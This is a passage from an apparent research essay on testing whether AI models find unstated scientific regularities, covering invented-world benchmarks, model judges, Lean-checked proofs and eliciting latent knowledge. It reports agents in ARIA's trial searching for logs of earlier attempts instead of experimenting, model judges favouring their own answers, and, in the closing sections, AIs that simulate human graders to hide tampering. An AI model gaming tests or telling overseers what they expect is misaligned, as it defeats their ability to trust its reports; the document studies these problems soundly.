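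A single confirmed drug is limited evidence about the model, even if the drug effect is real. If a team tests one prediction and it succeeds, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The result also means little without the success rate of drugs chosen in some other way. If 1% of the 4,000 drugs would work, one success would favour a model whose top choices work half the time over random selection by 50 to 1, but over a pharmacologist whose choices work 25% of the time by only 2 to 1.

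The number of drugs tested also matters. If 1% of drugs work, someone who tests ten at random has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one that works, and someone who tests 100 has a 63% chance. The ranking of the other 4,000 drugs is also almost entirely untested, because nobody knows how many of the drugs near the bottom would have worked.

Evo 2's laboratory tests are easier to interpret because the Arc Institute reports how many designs it tested. In 2025, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* argued that many tests of Evo 2's generated DNA resembled tests of recall, and that nobody had tried its genomes in living cells. The institute has since reported that 16 of 285 phage genomes designed with Evo 2 could reproduce and stop the target bacteria from growing. That is a success rate of 5.6% (95% interval roughly 3% to 9%). In another test, 4 of 24 designed DNA sequences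 were, as intended, at least twice as accessible in one type of human cell as in another.

These totals still need a comparison. The developers had trained Evo 2 further on thousands of genomes similar to the phage they wanted to redesign, so some designs may have worked because they stayed close to natural genomes. Testing genomes altered to the same degree by a simpler method would show how much Evo 2 contributed. For C2S-Scale, the equivalent would be testing perhaps 20 of its top drugs alongside 20 random ones and 20 chosen by pharmacologists, without telling the laboratory staff which were which.

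## Invented worlds whose laws only the testers know

Testing a prediction about cells can take months, and a correct prediction still doesn't show which regularity the model used, because nobody has a full list of the regularities in a cell. Testers can avoid both problems by inventing a world. They write a new law, simulate a system that obeys it, and give a model the data. They can then grade the model's predictions and any law it produces. The new law also can't have leaked into the training data, whereas general relativity could leak into the data of a model meant to be trained only on text from 1911 or earlier.

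Testers can also find out whether a model failed because its measurements were inadequate or because it missed the pattern in them. This is rarely possible in real science when the law is unknown. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) distinguished these causes in 490 failed investigations by AI agents in *Unsatz*, a benchmark of invented worlds. They took the true equations, left the coefficients blank, and fitted them to the measurements each agent had chosen to make. In 268 cases the fitted equations passed the tests the agent had failed, so the agent had enough data but had missed the equations. In another 180 the equations passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients. The measurements were inadequate in only the remaining 42.

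### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used invented facts to test whether a language model can state a pattern it picked up in training but was never told. They gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about where the coded cities lay in relation to known ones, such as the distance from City 50337 to Sydney. A single statement revealed little about a coded city's location, because the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away and the researchers had added noise to the distances.

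Afterwards they asked the models which city each code stood for, a question that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code went with which would have scored 20% by guessing. The models could also use what they had learned. When asked to pick a typical food of the coded city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

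The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and the distances were not in the prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt, still without allowing written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. So it had probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling distances when asked.

In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions and could then write correct definitions of most of the simple ones. It could also define unusual functions such as x + 883, but struggled with more complex ones. In a third task, models were trained on individual flips of a biased coin. They were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin. The researchers could tell from these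 probabilities which coin 22 of 24 models had been trained on, so a model's probabilities can contain information that its stated answer leaves out.

These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. A more lasting limitation is that every hidden answer was familiar, such as Paris or division by three. The model had to recognise a known thing from scattered evidence, which is probably easier than finding words for a pattern that has no name. More recent tests give models a better chance at the harder task by letting agents run experiments, analyse the results and write down a law.

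### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Vafa and colleagues' planetary network had the opposite gap: it predicted very well but had not learned the law. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies (their state) determine what happens next. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended only on this state, then compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. The copies often gave different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state and similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

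To find the law behind the network's force predictions, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Newton's law is:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. To check that the search worked, the researchers ran it on a very simple predictor that had access to the true state and averaged the two most similar examples. The search then found Newton's law all five times.

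In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to continue games of Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks had evidently kept the information they needed to produce legal moves and lost other details of the position.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the planetary failure largely to how Vafa's team set up the network. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from compounding. They also varied how many past positions the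 network received as input.

When a network was given only the last two positions, a probe could read the gravitational force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). When a network was given 100 positions, the probe read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The first network had learned something like Newton's theory, and the second something like Kepler's, which described orbits as ellipses without explaining them. The Kepler-like network also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected the one without the force law.

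This is good evidence that the design of a network affects which regularity it learns, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, the law implies:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions almost has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict the next one accurately. The simulations also gave every sun the same mass, so the network never had to infer it. In a field where the law is unknown, researchers wouldn't know which restriction to impose.

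### Separate scores for fit and structure

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded fourteen language models separately on prediction and structure. They collected 118 problems from published research in six disciplines and made two versions of each. In the real version, a model receives scientific data and writes a formula, which the researchers test on held-out data. Matching the best published formula scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

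In the parallel version, the researchers alter the published formula, for instance by adding a term, and build a simulator that follows the new law with realistic noise. The model chooses experiments and submits a formula, and another language model grades the formula's structure. A submission scores 0.25 if it captures only the relevant variables or the general trend, 0.5 if it gives the published formula, and 1 if it gives the complete hidden law.

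One problem uses the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with three seasonal waves and scored 0.78, beating a reference formula from the US government's atmospheric agency. In the parallel version, it scored 0.25 because it submitted a quadratic trend when the hidden law was exponential growth, although it had fitted an exponential before submitting. The two scores come from separate runs on different data, so they do not show that a single formula predicted well but had the wrong structure.

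The 0.25 may also be a harsh score. An exponential that matched GPT-5.5's quadratic in 1958, 1992 and 2026 would stay within 1.5 parts per million of it from 1958 to 2026, the only years the simulator covered. With noisy data from only those years, it would be hard to tell which curve was right, even though the two would be about 150 parts per million apart by 2100.

The real version provides better evidence. There, the researchers graded each formula on both fit and scientific validity, which included whether it obeyed known physical constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), barely above the 50% expected by chance. On a problem about how gold absorbs neutrons, the best-fitting formula included a second peak that was not in the data.

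The parallel version also shows how much models rely on memory. One problem is based on the Beer–Lambert law, which states that a solution's absorbance is proportional to its concentration and to the distance light travels through it. All fourteen models found the published form, but none found the full hidden law. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues gave the models only descriptions of the variables, with no data, and all fourteen could still write the published formula.

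All the models could recall the published formula in this way for 11 of the 118 problems, and none could for 46. In the parallel version, they recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time for the 11 familiar problems and 61% of the time for the 46 unfamiliar ones, but they found the complete law only 12% to 13% of the time in both groups. Memory evidently helps a lot with the published part and hardly at all with the addition. The rate of finding the complete law ranged from zero for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to 42% for GPT-6.

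### Worlds without a starting formula

Huang and colleagues start from a published law and tell the models which variables matter. In *Unsatz*, a program generates the equations at random, and for many of the worlds it discards any that match one of 300 named laws. The agent is told what it can measure and what each experiment costs, but not which variables matter, how many are hidden, or how anything interacts.

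In one world, the agent can measure two animal populations. The populations affect each other only indirectly, because each depletes a hidden resource that the other lives on. The agent can add animals, hold a population constant or change the supply of nutrients, and then has to write a program that describes the system. The benchmark estimates the program's coefficients, so poor curve-fitting does not count against a good idea.

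Ji and colleagues grade only the program's predictions. The tests use starting conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions the agent may not have been able to try, and runs up to ten times longer than usual. In most of the worlds, a program passes if its average error is less than a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest group of tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24.

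Altogether, 230 programs passed, and 224 of them differed from the true program in their terms. Some of these differences may be superficial, since the same function can often be written in several ways. But 25 of the passing programs had a different number of hidden variables from the true program.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a smaller trial that judges AI on whether it can state the rules. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a team of AI agents that experiments in five virtual worlds with laws unlike Earth's. Each world has about five hidden rules. According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world when it ran on GPT-5.5, but only two when it ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule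 with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

ARIA keeps the details of its rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are. The scoring is also generous. Wrong rules aren't penalized, so a long list of guesses could score well, and ARIA reports the best of three runs. An agent with an even chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per run, but about 3.4 in the best of three.

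An invented law can still leak to the models being tested. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked access to them. ARIA also worries that a world designed with a model's help may give models an unfair advantage. This concern applies to the parallel worlds of Huang and colleagues, where AI agents proposed the hidden variants.

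### Testing outside the range of the data

A wrong law can match the right one closely wherever there is data. In one of Huang's real problems, models had to describe how a measure of the proton's electric charge distribution changes with the momentum transferred in a collision. The data went up to 1.83 on the momentum scale, and the test went up to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas that fitted the data about equally well, but at 5.85 their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. It picked a reasonable one and scored 0.44, while eight of the fourteen models scored zero.

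Improving a law's fit to the data can make the law worse. In an *Unsatz* world with two populations, a DeepSeek model revised its program and cut the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revision had replaced a term that limited one population with one that let it grow without limit above a certain size. The population in the model's data never got that large at the supply levels where this was most dangerous.

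An explanation can fail in the same way while the result it supports looks correct. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held under the conditions it presented as evidence, but the agent defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or that held less generally than it claimed.

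Three agents, for example, measured what share of an event's photons arrived in the first fifth or quarter of the event. At 10 metres from the detector, this share was much higher for electrons than for muons (92% compared with 69% in one case), and the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. At 25 metres, both shares were 51%. Muons in fact have the sharper burst. At 10 metres, 37% of their photons arrive in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons. Electron events contain more photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons lengthen the event, so most of its photons fall within the first quarter.

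Eulig's main remedy is to repeat the agent's analysis under neighbouring conditions, which exposed the claims that were too general. Exposing the others required a measure that Eulig already knew to be sound, which nobody would have for an unknown regularity. The study covers only 28 runs in one simulation, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but the check takes little enough effort to apply to any claim that comes with a simulator.

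### Whether an equivalent program counts as the law

Researchers disagree about whether the 224 differently written programs show knowledge of the law. Ji and colleagues credit any program that predicts the system's behaviour, however it is written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the same view of networks in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, counting a law as learned when the output obeys it in new cases, "whatever its form inside the model".

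They fine-tuned six video generators on simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, then tested a subtle property of pendulums. The time T that a pendulum takes to swing back and forth increases with the largest angle of the swing, θ (in radians):

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

Here T₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing from 60° takes 7.1% longer than one from 10°. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos, yet five of the six generators came closer to the correct lengthening than to a simpler pendulum that takes the same time at every angle. They needed to see two seconds of a swing first. From a single picture of a lamp released at 60°, only one generator usually got it right, and another left the lamp hanging motionless in the air. A test using only single pictures would have wrongly suggested that most of the generators had not learned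 the law.

Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is not enough, since their Kepler-like network predicted orbits best without the force law. McCormick's argument that the same data can fit many mechanisms supports this. But those mechanisms respond differently to interventions, and McCormick defines a mechanism partly by such responses. On that definition, two programs that agree under every possible intervention describe the same mechanism. Kepler's and Newton's theories would not be equivalent. If something knocked a planet off course, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict wrongly until all 100 came from the new orbit, while one that computes the force from the last two would recover almost at once.

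This makes the behavioural view reasonable in principle, but no actual test includes every intervention. In the world with two hidden resources, GPT-6 Astra passed the tests with an error of 0.091, just under the limit of 0.1. Its program was wrong about which population depletes which resource, but the tests graded only the populations. An ecologist who used the program to decide which resource to protect from which animal could choose wrongly.

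Another way to test a law is to see whether it helps in a different world. Ji and colleagues gave agents a program from one world, then a new world that shared one mechanism with the first. Agents with a correct program solved the new world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In control worlds that lacked the shared mechanism, a correct program made little difference (2 of 42 compared with 1 of 64). Most of the correct programs were the worlds' original programs, supplied by the researchers. In the six cases where an agent had solved the first world itself, its program led to success in five, compared with two for agents starting from scratch. Six cases are too few to show whether a differently written program transfers as well as the original.

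One of these methods, comparing a program's terms with the true ones, cannot be used for a real unstated regularity because nobody has the true program. A laboratory can still use the others, testing a candidate law outside the range of its data, under new interventions and in related systems.

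## Grading answers to unsolved questions

An unsolved question has no answer key, unlike a law that the testers invented themselves. Testers can wait for someone to publish the result, which may take years, or look for a way to grade the answer now.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of its sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had no answers at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o then tried to answer each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, estimated the chance that the answer was right and the chance that an expert could solve the question. It also judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. The researchers kept 7,685 questions that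 seemed well posed and hard, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

Most of the questions are scientific, especially mathematical, but some ask for things like the title of a science-fiction book whose plot the asker half remembers. "Unsolved" means only that nobody had answered the question on the site. The answer may be in a paper that no visitor had read, so a model could answer some of these questions by recall.

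### Why checking seemed easier than answering

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 works. Nie and colleagues expected language models to also be better at checking answers to hard questions than at producing them. They tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but when it judged other models' answers, it was right 65% of the time. As models got stronger, they also improved faster at checking than at answering.

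Most of the answers were wrong, so the two percentages are not comparable. In the researchers' main comparison of checking methods, the reported figures imply that about 65 of 500 answers were right. A checker that rejected every answer would therefore have been 87% accurate, more accurate than any method they tried.

Precision (here, the share of approved answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the checker approves) are more informative. When the researchers simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it approved about 445 of the 500. Its recall was 91%, but its precision was 13%, the same as if it had approved every answer.

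To raise precision, the researchers built a filter with three layers. A model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real question. It then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times, and an answer must pass every time. With o3 as the checker, the filter had a precision of 31% on the exam questions, more than double the share of correct answers before filtering. Its recall was 34%, meaning it discarded about two-thirds of the correct answers.

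### What passed the filter

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 tried the 500 unsolved questions. For 144 questions, at least one answer passed the filter. Experts, who included some of the people who had asked the questions, could judge 91 of these, and 10 had a correct answer:

precision ≈ 10 / 91 ≈ 11%

Nie and colleagues note that it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the 91 judged answers were probably worse than the 53 unjudged ones. If the 91 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the precision would be roughly 6% to 19%. The precision across all 144 could be anywhere from 7% (10/144), if every unjudged answer is wrong, to 44% (63/144), if every one is right.

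Even at the highest of these figures, most approved answers were wrong. Many cited references that do not exist. The filter missed these, probably because its models were not searching the web. It still reduced the number of questions reviewers had to look at from 500 to 144.

Nobody knows how many right answers the filter rejected. In a small check, reviewers graded 100 answers from four models and found only one right answer. The filter had approved that answer and two wrong ones. The reviewers and the filter agreed on 98 of the 100 answers, mainly because both rejected almost everything.

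The project's public leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, still listed ten solved questions in June 2026. GPT-5's answers to 88 questions had passed the filter, more than any other model's, but none had been confirmed as correct. The leaderboard does not show how many of the 88 anyone had reviewed, so this is not evidence that GPT-5 did worse than o3-pro, which had four confirmed solutions. The leaderboard also included no models released in 2026. The shortage of reviewers limits what the project can measure, even if models improve.

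### Why model judges are weak substitutes

Repeating a check helps much less when the checker keeps making the same mistake, as o3 evidently did on the exam questions. When it judged each answer once, it approved about 115 of the 435 wrong ones, or 26%. If five checks each had an independent 26% chance of missing an error, all five would miss it only 0.26⁵ ≈ 0.1% of the time, and we would expect fewer than one wrong answer to pass all five. In fact, 25 did.

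Using several different models may not solve this, because they learn from much of the same text and can share misconceptions. Tu and colleagues collected forecasts of laboratory results, and the AI agents' rankings agreed more with each other than with the measurements. A panel of such agents could therefore all agree on a wrong answer.

Models can also favour their own answers. Nie and colleagues found that Gemini especially overrated its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated each other's, and Claude overrated every model's. The layered filter removed most of this bias. With simpler judges, the ranking of models was unstable, and four of the five models came first under at least one of six judges. An evaluator who used one of these judges on unsolved questions could not tell whether its ranking was correct.

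A judge without an answer key can rely only on an answer's text and its own beliefs, so it tends to reward plausibility. Training a model to win the judge's approval makes this worse, since the model may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Unstated regularities are especially hard to judge this way because a true pattern that nobody has described may look less plausible than a false one that resembles those in textbooks.

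### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much better grader. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program does not need a reference answer, so it can grade a proof that no person has found.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three did not (Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other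 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

A sign error would normally stop a proof from passing in Lean, but an error in the statement of the theorem might not. Fermat's Last Theorem is a simple illustration. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive" when translating this into Lean, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample. Lean would accept a one-line disproof, and it would be right to, because the mistranslated statement is false.

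People therefore still have to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses mean what mathematicians intended, and that the code does not assume the result as an extra axiom. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but in November 2026 Xena noted that nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean itself has also had the kind of bug that can let a false proof through.

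Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes Xena's count that around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not even state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result.

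In a more recent example, OpenAI posted six papers in December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while OpenAI argues in the papers that there are infinitely many.

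Mathematicians had already posed the problems in these releases, so the model mainly added the proofs. A model could also state and prove a theorem nobody had thought of, and Lean could check the proof just as well. Such a theorem would be a clear case of a regularity people had never articulated, although Lean's check would not show whether it was interesting. Lean also cannot check claims about the natural world, because their truth depends on measurements as well as logic.

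### Grading how an agent reached its claim

For claims about data, evaluators can grade the procedure instead of the answer. *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the data behind 40 published studies and a neutral research goal, but withheld the conclusions and set a literature cutoff before each study's publication date. The agents had to decide what to claim.

A language model then scored each claim on 29 criteria that the researchers had fixed in advance. Of the 100 points, 45 are for evidence that someone else can trace and verify. Another 15 are for robustness to reasonable changes in the analysis, and 15 are for control tests that rule out other explanations. The rest are for holding up on independent data (10), novelty (10), and specifying what would prove the claim wrong (5). Agents get no credit for tests they suggest but haven't run.

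One task shows how an answer can be graded without an answer key. The task uses data on the delay before light knocks an electron out of an atom or molecule. The curves contain sharp spikes that look like a physical resonance but could equally be an artefact of the method used to draw a smooth curve between the measurements. An agent can check by trying another method and seeing whether the spikes remain.

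The four agents tested all ran on the same DeepSeek model. Their overall scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3, with no statistically reliable differences. They earned 78% to 81% of the points for traceable evidence, but only 11% to 16% for controls and 9% to 14% for robustness. They earned almost nothing for testing claims on independent data, partly because the benchmark included tasks with no natural second dataset. The researchers plan to release fresh data only after an agent has recorded its claim and its criteria for success, a procedure much like preregistration.

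The scores still come from a model judge, and the researchers have not yet compared its verdicts with those of experts. But it is probably easier to judge whether an agent ran a control test than whether its claim is true. The novelty scores of 83% to 87% are less convincing because the studies date from 2018 to 2024, and the DeepSeek model may have been trained on some of them. The judge compares each claim only with literature from before the cutoff, so it would count a finding recalled from training as new.

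A good procedure can still lead to a false conclusion if a confound affects all the available data, even when the agent runs every sensible test.

### True discoveries and plausible falsehoods

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model cannot fully tell which of its own new ideas are true using its training data alone. If it could, it would not need an outside grader.

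They build on work by Kalai and Vempala on why language models make things up. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find new ones. A model whose probabilities reflect this will sometimes produce statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this assumption implies that almost none of the model's new statements would be discoveries.

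Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. They assume that, given the data, each of these has a probability of being true between α and β, where 0 < α ≤ β < 1. Let γ be the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model produces each statement. Then, among the frontier statements the model produces:

expected true statements / expected false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

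Because γ is between α and β, this ratio is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if every frontier statement has a 20% to 80% chance of being true, the model will on average produce at least one falsehood for every four discoveries, however it was trained.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that nothing on the frontier is certain. The paper does not prove that any real science has such a frontier, and it acknowledges that α and β are hard to estimate. It also assumes that each training document contains one statement and that the training data contains no false statements, but text from the internet does not meet these assumptions.

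Even if the assumptions hold, a model can still partly sort its ideas by reporting those with an 80% chance of being true and leaving out those with a 20% chance. It can also get new evidence, since an experiment could move a statement's probability close to 0 or 1. And the argument concerns missing information, not difficult reasoning. If a theorem follows from axioms in the training data, the data already determine that it is true, although finding the proof could take centuries.

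The paper's experiments test a related prediction, that models trained on more one-off facts will make more discoveries. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on chemical formulas and tested it on materials that entered a database later. The model found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the materials when no combination of elements appeared just once in its training set, and for 27.8% when every combination did. In another test, on unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training set, wrong formulas became more common along with right ones.

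These results fit the theory, but the task was much narrower than discovering a material. The prompt included the elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal structure, so the model mainly had to work out the proportions. The researchers also counted any formula other than the recorded one as wrong, even if it described another material that would have met the requirements.

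### Answers that nobody can check yet, or ever

Many answers that can't be verified now could be verified later. For example, DeepSeek R1's answer to a question about the physics of a gas is still labeled "Needs Human Verification" on UQ's *DeepSeek R1* page, but a physicist with the right expertise might be able to check it in an afternoon. Evaluators can store such answers with a date and grade them when an expert, a proof or a published result becomes available. Until then, they should report how many answers are still ungraded, because easily graded answers may not be typical.

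Other answers can be checked today, but doing so is expensive. A laboratory with enough money could test all of the more than 4,000 drugs that C2S-Scale ranked. When evaluators can afford to check only some answers, they should choose them at random. If a model gives 1,000 answers and a laboratory finds that 20 of a random 50 are right, the model's accuracy on all 1,000 is probably between about 28% and 54%. Testing the 50 most promising answers might produce more discoveries, but it would not show how accurate the other 950 were.

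A few answers are impossible to verify, even in principle. If two books fit a half-remembered plot equally well and the person who asked has died, nobody can find out which one they had read. In mathematics, the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Lean can check the proof that the hypothesis is independent of those axioms, but it cannot use them to grade an answer of "true" or "false". Questions like these should not count towards a score, since a model could not earn credit for knowing the answer.

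It is easy to put a question in this last category too soon. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from the dark lines in its spectrum.

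## Getting a model's own judgement when no one can supply labels

When nobody can grade an answer, an evaluator can still try to find out whether the answer is the model's own best judgement. This is useful to know if the model has done well on similar questions that people can check. But a model may give the answer people expect even when its internal activity contains better information. Using models as judges, as was done to filter the answers to unsolved questions, doesn't solve this problem, because they also tend to favour answers that sound plausible.

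### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that operates a vault's security equipment to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose videos look good to them.

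Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, since the camera still shows a diamond only because of it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report that information.

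Developers could add a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it copies the mistakes.

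The same could happen with an unstated regularity. Suppose a model has learned a sign of disease in retinal photographs that doctors have not noticed, and developers train it to answer questions using doctors' diagnoses as labels. Given a new photograph that shows the sign, the model might report the disease, or it might report what a doctor would conclude. The second answer would hide the knowledge the evaluator was looking for.

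Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact. But if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, translating its information into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than simulating a person. Another is to have people devise the tampering, so that they can label it correctly even when an observer would miss it, but this covers only tricks that a person could think of.

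They wanted a method that would work in every conceivable case, so they rejected a proposal once they could imagine a case where it failed. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### When correct feedback makes honesty optimal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the problem precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams contain facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards, with arrows showing what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent can observe the fact before deciding.

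In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody has measured it directly, so the developers cannot reward an answer for matching the actual sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest but untruthful decision.

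Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Then:

expected reward for answering y = P(y is true | what the agent observes)

An agent that maximises its expected reward will give the answer it considers most probable, which is the honest one. A referee who thinks there is a 70% chance that a player is offside expects a reward of 0.7 for saying so and 0.3 for saying the opposite. Honesty is still optimal if the grader occasionally makes random errors. If 10% of the grades are wrong at random, the expected rewards become 0.66 and 0.34.

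Honest answers will also be true if the agent's observations are sufficient to determine the answer and the agent is capable enough to have an accurate model of the world.

Predictable errors in the grading are more harmful. If graders always mistake a certain kind of fake for a real diamond, an agent that detects the fake will get a higher score by saying the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if graders make such learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will simulate the grader instead of answering honestly.

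Their main theorem concerns graders who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent and a grader simulator then earn the same rewards in training, so a training method that does not distinguish between equally successful agents may produce either. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. The theorem would also not apply to a method that used the agent's internal activity to favour honest agents, though Friedl and colleagues do not offer one.

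### Searching for labels that predict one another

If human labels can teach a model to imitate people, one response is to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm in which a language model labels its own training examples. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Given a set of claims, it searches for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

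score = α × Σ log p(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is high when the labels all seem to follow a single concept the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. The constant α weights this sum against a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. Without the penalty, the search can give every claim the same label, since identical labels are easy to predict.

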